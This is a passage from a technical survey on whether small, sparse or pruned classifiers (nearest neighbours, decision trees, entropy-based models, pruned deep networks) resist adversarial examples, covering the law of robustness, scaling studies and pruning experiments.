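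Later work confirmed the behaviour far from the data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that, under a mild condition, a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident if the input moves far enough along almost every direction, while an RBF network's probabilities become nearly uniform. However, the theorem requires unbounded inputs, and pixel values are bounded. It also does not apply close to real images, where adversarial examples lie.

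*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) puts RBF units in the last layer of a deep network and lets the network reject inputs that it scores below a threshold. The paper reports that these networks resisted several attacks with only slightly worse classification, and that few adversarial examples transferred between them and ordinary convolutional networks. Rejecting low-confidence inputs is sensible, but it changes the task, and an attacker who only needs the system to refuse a legitimate input can still succeed.

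### Nearest neighbours

A $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples and labels a new input by majority vote among the $k$ closest. For $k = 1$ it comes with a simple guarantee. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the distance from the input to the nearest example with the label that the classifier gives, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the nearest example with any other label. Changing the input by $\delta$ alters each distance by at most $\|\delta\|$, so the answer stays the same as long as

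$$\|\delta\| < \frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{same}}}{2}.$$

The guarantee is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, which is only 2 here, so it is far more useful than it was for AlexNet. If the nearest "7" is at distance 6 and the nearest other digit at distance 8, no change smaller than 1 can fool the classifier.

Label noise makes $k$-nearest-neighbour classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues proved that if $k$ stays fixed while the training set grows, the distance to an adversarial example shrinks to zero wherever both labels have a nonzero probability. With enough data, every small neighbourhood there contains a point whose $k$ nearest examples all have the less common label, and an attacker can move the input to that point. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal this vulnerability. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the accuracy of the 1-nearest-neighbour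 classifier tends to 90.5% as the data grow, even though its robustness tends to zero.

Using more neighbours, $k$, averages out the noise. Wang and colleagues showed that if $k$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d\,n\log n}$, for $n$ examples with $d$ features, the classifier becomes as robust as the ideal one that always picks the more probable label. If the ideal classifier has adversarial examples nearby, nearest neighbours will too. The required $k$ is also very large. For 2,000 images of digits with 784 pixels each, the formula gives about 3,450, leaving out a constant factor, which is more than the number of images.

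So they kept $k = 1$ and cleaned the training set instead. Their method keeps an example if its label agrees with a clear majority around it and with all the training examples within a radius $r$. It then adds as many of the remaining examples as it can without leaving two differently labelled ones within $r$ of each other. They tested this on a synthetic two-dimensional set, on "1" against "7" from MNIST, and on predicting the age of abalones from seven measurements. One white-box attack moved each input straight towards the nearest example with a different label. A second attacked a smooth substitute model trained on the same data.

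The cleaned classifier was more accurate than the standard one at every attack size on the synthetic and abalone data. On the digits, it was slightly less accurate under small attacks and more accurate under large ones. Like all accuracies measured with attacks, these are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares nearest neighbours with an adversarially trained network on MNIST. Under an iterative gradient attack with a budget of 0.5, the network's accuracy fell to 0%, while nearest neighbours still classified 78% of the same altered digits correctly. This is not decisive evidence that the simpler model is more robust, because the attack was aimed at the network and only transferred to nearest neighbours. And if the budget is in $L_\infty$, as is usual for this attack, 78% cannot be the robust accuracy of any classifier. An attacker with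 that budget can turn every digit into the same uniformly grey square, and a classifier that gives the same label to every such square can be right for only one of the ten digits.

The paper also attacks nearest neighbours with a method designed for them, which moves the input away from neighbours in the right class and towards neighbours in other classes. The altered digits began to look like the digits they imitated, unlike those that fooled the network. This is better evidence for nearest neighbours than the 78%, because a change that makes a "4" look like a "9" to a person is hardly an adversarial example. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) summarises the proposed explanation, which is that real images occupy a thin region of pixel space and the territory around each stored example extends far outside it, in the directions that attacks on networks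 are thought to exploit.

A distance-based classifier can perform only as well as its features allow. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) attacks systems that identify people from neural recordings. Two of its classifiers, nearest-centroid and naive Bayes, fit no decision boundary of their own, so the paper attributes the success of the attacks to the geometry of the features. The attacks also succeeded against a linear SVM, which does fit a boundary.

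### Decision trees and forests

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests on single features, such as whether a pixel is brighter than some threshold. A random forest combines the votes of many trees. Neither has a useful gradient, because the output is constant between thresholds and jumps when a feature crosses one. Gradient attacks therefore fail on trees whether or not the trees are robust, and anyone who evaluated trees with only these attacks would mistake gradient masking for robustness.

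Demontis and colleagues got round this by transferring attacks from other models to forests of 30 trees. On the digits "8" and "9", small $L_2$ changes computed against most of the other models easily fooled the forests. The researchers found one tree that classified an image as "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and as "9" otherwise. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Training had set the threshold at a value found in the data, which lies very close to black when a pixel is nearly always black in one class. Such a pixel separates ordinary digits well, but an attacker can cross the threshold with a tiny change. An $L_2$ attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross some such threshold in every tree.

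The forests were much more robust on the Android apps, where the attacker could add only a few features, because a few features rarely affect all the trees. Sparse linear classifiers show roughly the opposite pattern, since they are weakest against an attacker who concentrates on a few features. However, the Android attacks were transferred too, and the forests may be less robust against an attacker who knows the forest and could pick the features on which most trees depend.

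Some attacks are designed for trees. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) wrote the search for the smallest input change that fools the model as an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each threshold. A standard solver can solve this problem exactly. Both random forests and boosted trees, which are added one at a time to correct earlier errors, were very easy to fool on handwritten digits.

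The simple structure of trees also makes it easier to train them for robustness and to prove that they are robust. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) does this for boosted trees. If every tree has a single split, the worst case under an $L_\infty$ attack can be computed exactly by treating each feature separately. For deeper trees, adding up the worst cases of the individual trees gives a safe bound. The trained trees had certified error rates competitive with those of the convolutional networks that researchers could certify at the time. Their robustness came from training against the attacker, and ordinary trees lack it. Work on making such training more efficient continues, for example in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025).

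### Entropy-based classifiers and minimal adversarial distance

Illia Horenko, a mathematician at the university in Kaiserslautern, has proposed a family of small classifiers for which the smallest adversarial change can be calculated instead of searched for. Horenko (2023), in *On existence, uniqueness and scalability of adversarial robustness and control measures*, defines the minimal adversarial distance of an input $x$ with label $L$ as the solution of

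$$\min_{\tilde x}\ \|x - \tilde x\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad P_L(x) - P_L(\tilde x) \ge \delta,$$

where $P_L$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the label and $\delta$ is a chosen drop. Some features, such as a patient's age, may be off limits.

This distance can differ from the size of the smallest change that fools the model. For $\delta = 0.1$, a drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.89 satisfies the condition but leaves the answer the same. The distance also depends on how extreme a model's probabilities are, so it is a doubtful way to rank different model families. A model whose probabilities stay between 0.4 and 0.6 has no inputs that satisfy the condition for $\delta = 0.5$, and neither does the constant classifier.

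Horenko's question is when the nearest such input exists, is unique and is cheap to compute. His first theorem assumes that near $x$ the probability determines the input uniquely. He calls this a very strong assumption. It is in fact impossible for a continuous probability that depends on two or more features, because many inputs then share the same probability. Logistic regression escapes the difficulty because its probability depends only on a weighted sum $\theta \cdot x$, and the problem reduces to finding the distance to a plane. (The closed formula printed in the preprint is exact only if a single feature can change; with several, it omits the terms that link them.)

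The main result concerns the entropy-based classifier eSPA. It divides the input space into $K$ cells, each containing the points closest to one centre, and gives every point in a cell the same class probabilities. The feature weights sum to one, and an entropy term in the training objective controls how evenly they are spread. *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025), which uses the method to predict El Niño, explains that a very strong entropy term makes the weights equal. With a weak term, a few features can dominate, so the model can be sparse as well as small.

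To find the minimal adversarial distance, one computes the nearest point in each cell where the probability of the label is lower by at least $\delta$, and keeps the closest of these points. Each cell has flat sides, so finding its nearest point is a quadratic program with a single solution, and there are at most $K - 1$ of these programs. Two cells can tie, in which case the nearest input isn't unique. The gradient is zero inside a cell, so PGD would fail on eSPA as it does on trees. The exact calculation is therefore useful for measuring robustness, though the distance it finds may still be short.

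Horenko compared eSPA with the best-performing neural networks and boosted forests he could find for each task. The synthetic task was to separate two intertwined spirals in two dimensions, with 512 training points. When he increased the number of turns from two to four and kept the amount of data the same, the adversarial distances became shorter, as one would expect when the arms of the spirals lie closer together.

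eSPA had the best predictions on both biomedical tasks, with an AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.98 for health insurance claims and 0.90 for deaths among heart patients. Horenko then used the minimal changes as proposals for treatment. He calculated that about 48% of the claimants could have avoided their claims by adjusting their weight, daily steps and smoking, and about 23% of the patients who died could have halved their risk.

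These numbers don't measure resistance to attack. If anything, the aim is the opposite of robustness, since a short distance means an easy treatment but a fragile classifier. The numbers also describe only the model's predicted probabilities. Changing a patient's blood values won't necessarily make the patient less likely to die, because the model learned correlations rather than causes.

Two papers from 2025 extend the approach. *Entropic perspective on AI resilience, data-minimal learning and optimal control* (Horenko, 2025) uses the mathematics of optimal attacks to generate new training data. Horenko claims the models are orders of magnitude simpler than boosted forests, deep networks and transformers, and predict better, but the paper does not compare their robust accuracy. *An entropy-optimal path to humble AI* (Bassetti, Pospíšil and colleagues, including Horenko, 2025) addresses overconfident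 models. No independent group appears to have tested whether entropy-based classifiers are harder to fool than a network with the same ordinary accuracy.

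## The case that robustness needs a larger model

Small and sparse models are easier to analyse than large ones, but they may lack the capacity to be robust. Classifying an image correctly under every alteration available to an attacker may take more parameters than classifying only the original correctly. If so, pruning removes capacity that robustness depends on.

### Small networks under adversarial training

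Mądry and colleagues explain the idea with two classes of points on a plane. A straight line easily separates the classes. An $L_\infty$ attacker can move each point anywhere within a square centred on it. The line cuts through some of these squares, so the points at their centres have adversarial examples. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend around them, and a linear classifier can't represent such a boundary.

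They tested this on MNIST with a series of convolutional networks, each about twice as large as the one before, and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The smallest had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units. Small networks learned to recognise digits under ordinary training, but under adversarial training with PGD they gave the same answer for every image. As the networks grew, their loss on adversarial examples fell. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimated from the published graph that robust accuracy jumps from about 10%, the accuracy of a constant classifier, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reaches about 95% at around 3 million.

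The collapse of the small networks leaves open whether a small network can be robust, because training may have failed to find one that exists. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that training often fails this way when it uses the full attack budget from the start, and recommends raising the budget gradually. As evidence, it cites small robust networks that other researchers obtained by pruning large ones.

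Mądry and colleagues also reported that larger networks withstood one-step attacks better even when trained only on unaltered images. This finding is less secure, because *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found the same improvement against attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, but none against the Carlini–Wagner attack. The larger networks had smaller gradients, so the improvement looks like gradient masking.

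Comparisons between different designs are harder still to interpret. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene or photograph. E-Net, with 1.5 MB of parameters, was about as vulnerable as Dilated-Net, with 512.6 MB. The larger network did better only against one-step attacks strong enough for a person to notice. The two networks differ in much more than size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capacity. The better evidence for capacity comes from networks of a single design trained against attacks.

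### A task that defeats every linear classifier

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed a task for which robustness provably requires extra capacity. Each input is a list of features, and the features and the label are all either +1 or −1. Each feature independently agrees with the label 51% of the time. The attacker may shift every feature by up to 0.5.

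A single feature is almost worthless, but 10,000 of them together are strong evidence. A linear classifier that adds them up and takes the sign of the sum is right about 98% of the time. On average 5,100 features agree with the label and 4,900 disagree, so the sum typically lies only 200 from zero. The attacker can move it by 5,000. (The average contribution of a feature is therefore 0.02. Nakkiran's proof has 0.01, a slip that makes no difference at this budget.)

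Sparse weights don't rescue the linear classifier. If it gives equal weight to some of the features and ignores the rest, it withstands the attack only when more than three quarters of the features it uses agree with the label. The resulting accuracies follow from the binomial distribution:

| Features used | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% |
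| 101 | 58% | below 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 98% | below 0.001% |

When the evidence is spread evenly over the features, as it is here, sparsity doesn't help a linear classifier even against $L_\infty$ attacks. The sparsest classifier has the highest robust accuracy, but that accuracy is barely above chance. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier makes errors under attack on a share of inputs that doesn't shrink as features are added.

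A slightly more complex classifier rounds each feature to −1 or +1 before adding them up. A shift of 0.5 never changes a rounded value, so the classifier's robust accuracy is the same as its ordinary accuracy, about 98%.

Nakkiran concedes that rounding adds fairly little complexity, and gives a second construction in which the gap in complexity between ordinary and robust classifiers is exponential. One feature contains a faint copy of the label, and the others encode the label in a way that takes an extremely long calculation to decode. An ordinary classifier reads the faint feature. An attacker can erase that feature with a small change, so a robust classifier has to do the calculation.

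Other researchers had suggested that some tasks force a choice between accuracy and robustness. In Nakkiran's examples, the task allows both, and the choice arises only if the classifier must be simple. But he designed the tasks to have this property, and he says the very hard function in the second one is unlikely to occur in nature. The constructions prove that robustness can require more capacity, but they don't establish whether it does for photographs.

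### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved a much more general result. Take a training set of $n$ examples with $d$ features each, and suppose the labels contain some random noise. Suppose also that a model with $p$ parameters fits these labels with a smaller average squared error than the noise alone would cause, which means that it has memorised part of the noise. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant $L$ for $L_2$ changes satisfies

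$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Fitting $n$ labels takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with the number of data points, takes about $nd$.

The proof counts functions, treating the labels as coin tosses that give −1 or +1. It starts with one function, with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before seeing the data. In high dimensions, a function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so at least one of the outputs −1 and +1 has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that the function fits all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters of limited precision can represent roughly $e^p$ different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For a reasonable chance that at least one of them fits the labels, $p$ must be at least $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this gives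 the law.

The bound is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke show this by placing a smooth bump on each training example, as high as the example's label and narrow enough not to overlap the other bumps. The sum of the bumps fits every label with a moderate Lipschitz constant and takes $n(d+1)$ numbers to store. This is a radial basis function network with one centre per training example, so a very simple kind of model can fit the data robustly, though only if it is large.

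CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 pixel values, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 3.9 for a network with 10 million parameters. Pruning the network to 1 million parameters raises the bound to about 12.4. These figures assume that images are scaled to a typical length of 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1. If an image's score is 1 away from the decision boundary, dividing that margin by the Lipschitz constant could certify changes of up to 0.26 before pruning, but only 0.08 afterwards.

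The zeros in a pruned network count little or not at all as parameters. Bubeck and Sellke prove a version of the law for sparse weights in which the number of non-zero weights, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, replaces $p$. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) describes a refinement by Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), whose count of effective parameters includes the information about the training data contained in the choice of which weights to keep.

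Bubeck and Sellke also conclude that distillation does not avoid the law, because a large teacher can improve the bound for a small student by at most a factor logarithmic in the teacher's size. However, the law applies only to a student that fits the noisy labels too closely, so it does not cover one that learns from a teacher's probabilities without reproducing the noise.

### What the law assumes

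Any model that doesn't memorise noise can avoid this requirement in the same way. Bubeck and Sellke point out that training could stop once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments in which early stopping helped robustness. It is also unclear how much noise a clean data set like MNIST contains. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat the few percent of digits that good models get wrong as the noise.

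The law requires that a small change to the parameters changes the model's output only a little, and that no parameter is enormous. Otherwise a few parameters could encode a great deal of the training set in their digits. Bubeck and Sellke proved that the limit on weight size is necessary for networks with three or more layers. It appears to be unnecessary for two layers. Peter reports that a July 2026 preprint by Shmalo proves the two-layer law, up to one logarithmic factor, for weights of any size when the activation function is piecewise linear, as ReLU is.

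The hardest assumption to check on real images is isoperimetry, which means that slowly changing functions are nearly constant on most of the data. It holds for high-dimensional Gaussian distributions, for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, and, in the form the law needs, for mixtures of these. Real images probably occupy a much thinner region of pixel space, so the number of pixels is only an upper limit on the relevant $d$. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 effective dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 had 100 effective dimensions, the bounds in the example would be 0.7 and 2.2 instead of 3.9 and 12.4. Pruning would still raise the bound by the same factor, but the bound for the larger network would barely constrain it.

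*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and obtains weaker laws. In Peter's summary, one of them removes the factor $d$, leaving a bound of $\sqrt{n/p}$. For the pruned CIFAR-10 network this bound is about 0.2, which rules out almost nothing. The large numbers in the example therefore depend on isoperimetry.

The original law also covers only models with a single output, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten. Peter extends it to $K$ outputs, but the extension divides the bound by $\sqrt{K}$. For ten outputs, this lowers the bound from 12.4 to 3.9. The division by $\sqrt{K}$ is unnecessary if the label noise doesn't depend on the input.

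Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, an exercise they called highly speculative. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that robustness needs roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. The networks became robust somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, which is closer to that prediction than to the 60,000 expected from fitting the labels alone. But the experiments measured accuracy on test images under $L_\infty$ attacks, while the law relates training error to the worst-case slope in $L_2$. For ImageNet, the same reasoning predicted a need for at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the robustly trained networks of 2021 had between 100 million and 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that this might be why robust ImageNet models did not yet exist.

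A newer result by Peter, von Berg and colleagues (2026) is closer to what attacks measure. It gives an upper bound on the average distance from an input to the decision boundary for classifiers that fit all their training labels. The bound is proportional to $p/(n\sqrt{d})$, where $p$ is the logarithm of the number of functions the model can represent and must be at least $n$. Cutting $p$ to a tenth would also cut the bound to a tenth, a steeper penalty than in the original law.

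### Why a large network can still be fragile

The law is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it limits how smooth the best pruned network can be. It doesn't imply that a network with enough parameters to be smooth is smooth, or that pruning always makes a network less smooth. If the dense CIFAR-10 network in the example has a Lipschitz constant of 100, that constant is far above both bounds, and pruning could either reduce or increase it.

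In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved that ordinary training can produce a fragile network however many parameters it has. They studied two-layer ReLU networks on data that form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. Each cluster has one of two labels, and the directions from the origin to the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular. The clusters are far enough apart that a robust classifier is possible.

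They construct a network with one neuron per cluster. Each neuron outputs zero except near its own cluster, so the network responds to changes in only one direction around any given input. A linear classifier that adds up all the cluster directions, each with the sign of its label, is just as accurate but responds to changes in all of them. For example, 25 clusters in 10,000 dimensions could have centres exactly at right angles, each at distance 100 from the origin. An attacker starting from a cluster centre then needs a change of size 20 to fool the linear classifier and at least 50 to fool the network. With 100 clusters, a change of size 10 is enough to fool the linear classifier, but fooling the network still takes at least 50.

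Training finds a network that behaves like the linear classifier. Frei and colleagues analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow converges to a network that classifies new examples correctly but can be fooled by a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. The robust network withstands changes of order $\sqrt{d}$. A single direction of change works for nearly all inputs and for every network that training could converge to. The result holds for any number of neurons, so widening the network doesn't help. If the clusters are tight, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is robust on the same data.

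The theorem covers only two-layer networks, $L_2$ changes, clustered data and training on unaltered examples. It doesn't apply to adversarial training, which searches for a different solution. Even so, it rules out the simplest reading of the law of robustness, that adding parameters makes an ordinary network robust. Robustness also depends on the type of model. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which simplified networks with random features stayed fragile at every size. Another kind of simplified network, with a suitable activation function, became robust once it had about $nd$ parameters, as the law would allow.

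### Robust accuracy, size, data and compute

Adversarially trained networks do become more robust as they grow, but size is only one of the things that matter. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They trained eight networks of one design, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generative models. They then fitted the loss with a formula of the form

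$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images. A larger network reduces only the first term. When the images are good, the best use of ten times as much computing is to make both the network and the data set about three times larger.

The formula implied that one of the leading networks of 2023 was too large for its training budget. That network had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing budget to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%. They also calculated that a network half the optimal size needs about 10% more computing to match the optimal one. Moderate reductions in size therefore require little extra computing if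 more data can make up for them.

Their best network was nevertheless very large, with more than 316 million parameters. It was trained on 500 million images and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. This was a record in July 2024. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% seven years earlier, under a weaker attack.

Extra data can make a network more robust even though, in the law of robustness, a larger $n$ raises the bound on the Lipschitz constant. The law applies only to networks that memorise noise, and a network is much less able to memorise 500 million images than 50,000, so with enough extra data the law may no longer apply.

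Scale alone won't bring robust accuracy to 100%. The fitted formula levels off near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Part of the remaining error comes from invalid images in the benchmark. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. The researchers classed 727 as invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Leaving these out raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. If people recognise all the images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, though this figure is based on only three people.

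### Language models

For language models, the benefit of size depends on the task. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested classifiers fine-tuned from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families, and larger ones weren't always more robust. Within Qwen2.5, size seemed to help with film reviews but not with spam, and on one task tested only with Pythia it made no difference. On a test of whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests, however, robustness rose steadily with size. Two other papers study unusual inputs instead of attacks, and both find diminishing returns. In *FLUKE* (2025), changing the wording of arithmetic problems hurt Llama 3.1 far less at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, with little further gain at 405 billion, and added negations remained difficult at every size. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*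 (2026) tests models on words split into unfamiliar pieces. Robustness improved most between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and only modestly between 8 billion and 14 billion.

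## Pruned deep networks under ordinary training

Pruning could make a deep network more or less robust, because it may lower the Lipschitz constant but also removes capacity that robustness may need. Networks trained only on unaltered data are useful for measuring the net effect, because nothing in their training directly rewards robustness. The pruning discussed here removes individual weights scattered through the network but keeps all the neurons.

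### Magnitude pruning

Nearly all the early experiments used magnitude pruning, which assumes that a weight close to zero contributes little. It works as follows:

1. Train a dense network as usual.
2. Rank the weights by absolute value and set the smallest ones to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining weights while the zeros stay at zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is sparse enough, or stop after one round ("one-shot" pruning).

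The ranking can cover the whole network or one layer at a time. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) uses a global ranking to delete between 20% and 80% of the weights. A global ranking can delete most or all of a layer whose weights are small. Guo and colleagues avoid this by deleting the same share from every layer. They usually delete a third of the remaining weights per round, so six rounds leave about 9% of the weights and eleven leave about 1%.

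Retraining matters most at high sparsity. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, pruned a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, without retraining it. Its accuracy on PACS, a set of pictures in seven classes, was 84.4% before pruning, 84.3% with the smallest 40% of weights deleted, and 46.9% with 80% deleted. With retraining, networks can often lose more than 90% of their connections and keep their ordinary accuracy, which is therefore a poor guide to what else pruning has changed.

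### The argument from the Lipschitz constant

Guo and colleagues gave the main theoretical argument that pruning should improve robustness. Their argument starts from the guaranteed distance, which is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. This distance grows if pruning lowers the constant without changing the margin.

The next step bounds the constant for a ReLU network. As long as the same neurons stay active, such a network is a linear function of its input, and its slope is a product of weight matrices with the rows or columns of silent neurons removed. Let $W_1, \dots, W_m$ be the weight matrices of the hidden layers, and let $v_j$ be the difference between the output weights of the correct class and those of rival class $j$. Let $D_i(x')$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in layer $i$ that is active at input $x'$ and a 0 for each silent one. Then

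$$L_j \le \|v_j\| \; \max_{x'} \prod_{i=1}^{m} \|D_i(x')\|\,\|W_i\|,$$

where $x'$ ranges over the inputs near $x$ and the norms are chosen to match the attacker's.

Guo and colleagues then suppose that pruning deletes each weight in layer $i$ at random with probability $\alpha_i$. They prove that the average Lipschitz constant satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L_j] \le C\,\big(1 - \eta(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m; x)\big),$$

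where $C$ depends only on the weights before deletion and $\eta$ grows with every $\alpha_i$. More deletion means a lower bound on the right, so they conclude that a network with weights to spare should become more robust as it becomes moderately sparser. They expect the same from sparser activations.

### Where the argument is weak

The theorem guarantees almost nothing at realistic sizes. The norm of $D_i$ is 1 if any neuron in the layer is active and 0 otherwise. In the proof, $\eta$ comes from the chance that deletion makes the whole last hidden layer inactive. LeNet-300-100 is a digit network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. If half of the first 300 are active on some digit and pruning deletes 90% of the connections at random, a neuron in the second layer loses its connections to all 150 active neurons with probability $0.9^{150}$, or about one in seven million. The chance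 that this happens to all 100 neurons is around $10^{-686}$. At 99% sparsity it is still only about $10^{-65}$. Even if it did happen, the network would be robust only in the way that a constant classifier is, because it would give every nearby input the same scores.

A more promising version of the argument would use the weight norms, which also shrink when weights are removed. Deleting a random 90% of a matrix's weights leaves on average a tenth of the sum of squares, so the norm, which is the square root of that sum, falls to about 32% of its original value. Magnitude pruning shrinks the norm less because it removes the smallest weights, which contribute least to it. If the weights follow a bell curve, the smallest 90% hold about 56% of the sum of squares, and deleting them reduces the norm only to 66%. Deleting the smallest half reduces it by less than 4%.

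Random deletion is also a poor model of pruning because it reduces accuracy much more. When Sazdar and colleagues deleted a random 20% of their ResNet's weights without retraining, accuracy on PACS fell from 84.4% to 20.0%. The magnitude-pruned network with the same sparsity lost only 0.2 percentage points.

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can also fall while the constant itself stays the same or rises. Products of layer norms are very loose bounds, as the figure of about 790,000 for AlexNet showed, so they can fall a long way without the constant falling. The law of robustness gives a lower bound that rises as weights are removed, although only for networks that memorise noise.

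The largest gap in the argument is that the theorem leaves out the margin. As with a linear classifier, scaling down the weights shrinks the margin and the sensitivity to input changes together, so the network becomes no more robust. Pruning could do much the same. Retraining then changes both again, because the remaining weights can grow to restore the margins. The theorem treats those weights as fixed, so it doesn't describe the retrained networks that people attack in practice.

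One of the study's referees raised a related doubt in a review published by the conference (NIPS, 2018). In the experiments, robustness drops sharply beyond a certain sparsity, whereas the bound keeps improving as sparsity increases. The margin can explain the drop, since a network with too few weights can no longer separate the classes. Under that explanation, the effect of pruning has to be measured at every level of sparsity, including moderate ones.

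### Experiments on digits and small photographs

Guo and colleagues pruned four kinds of network. For MNIST they used LeNet-300-100, with 98.20% accuracy on unaltered digits, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 99.11%. For CIFAR-10 they trained ten copies of a VGG-like network with 12 convolutional layers (93.01% accuracy) and ten of a ResNet with 31 convolutional layers (92.89%). They left the first and last layers of the CIFAR-10 networks dense, because pruning those layers lowers ordinary accuracy early in the pruning process.

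They used the same attacks as on their linear classifiers: the fast gradient sign method and a randomised variant for $L_\infty$, and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner for $L_2$. Pruning raised both robust accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attacks and the average $L_2$ distance, until the networks became too sparse and both fell. The rise in $L_2$ distance is more surprising, since pruning had not helped the linear classifiers against the $L_2$ attacks.

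It is also the better evidence, because DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner take many steps, and an awkward gradient at the starting point is less likely to defeat both. The $L_\infty$ figures come from attacks that follow the gradient only once. Guo and colleagues tried neither PGD nor transferred examples, so they did not rule out gradient masking. They also computed CLEVER scores, which don't depend on any attack, but masking can inflate those too. One warning sign was that the ResNets withstood some DeepFool examples on CIFAR-10, and in those cases the researchers disregarded every step of the attack after the first.

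### Pruning too far

As a network is pruned, its robustness can start to fall before its ordinary accuracy does, particularly when robustness is measured by $L_2$ distance. To examine this, Guo and colleagues downloaded two extremely sparse digit-classification networks from earlier compression work, together with the dense networks they came from.

| Network | Weights at zero | Accuracy, fast gradient sign | Average DeepFool distance |
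|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, pruned | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, pruned | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The sparse LeNet-5 is less robust than the dense one on both measures, and DeepFool can fool it with a change about 36% smaller. The results for LeNet-300-100 are mixed. The pruned network does nearly 12 points better under the one-step attack, but its average distance to an adversarial example is a fifth shorter. Both results may be right, because the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks exploit different weaknesses. But a one-step attack can also miss adversarial examples that exist, and without PGD results there is no way to tell whether the 12-point gain reflects real robustness.

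These are single networks from a different pruning method, so the table can't show the sparsity at which robustness starts to fall. It does support the advice Guo and colleagues drew from it, to measure robustness during aggressive pruning and not rely on ordinary accuracy.

### A penalty on activations

Guo and colleagues also made the activations sparser while leaving the weights dense. They added the sum of the absolute activations to the training loss as a penalty, which pushes many neurons to output zero. The table shows what share of the neurons feeding the last layer output zero. In the first row for each network, the penalised network has the same ordinary accuracy as the unpenalised one.

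| Network | Silent neurons | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, fast gradient sign | DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45.3% | 98.20% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 75.9% | 98.27% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95.2% | 97.96% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
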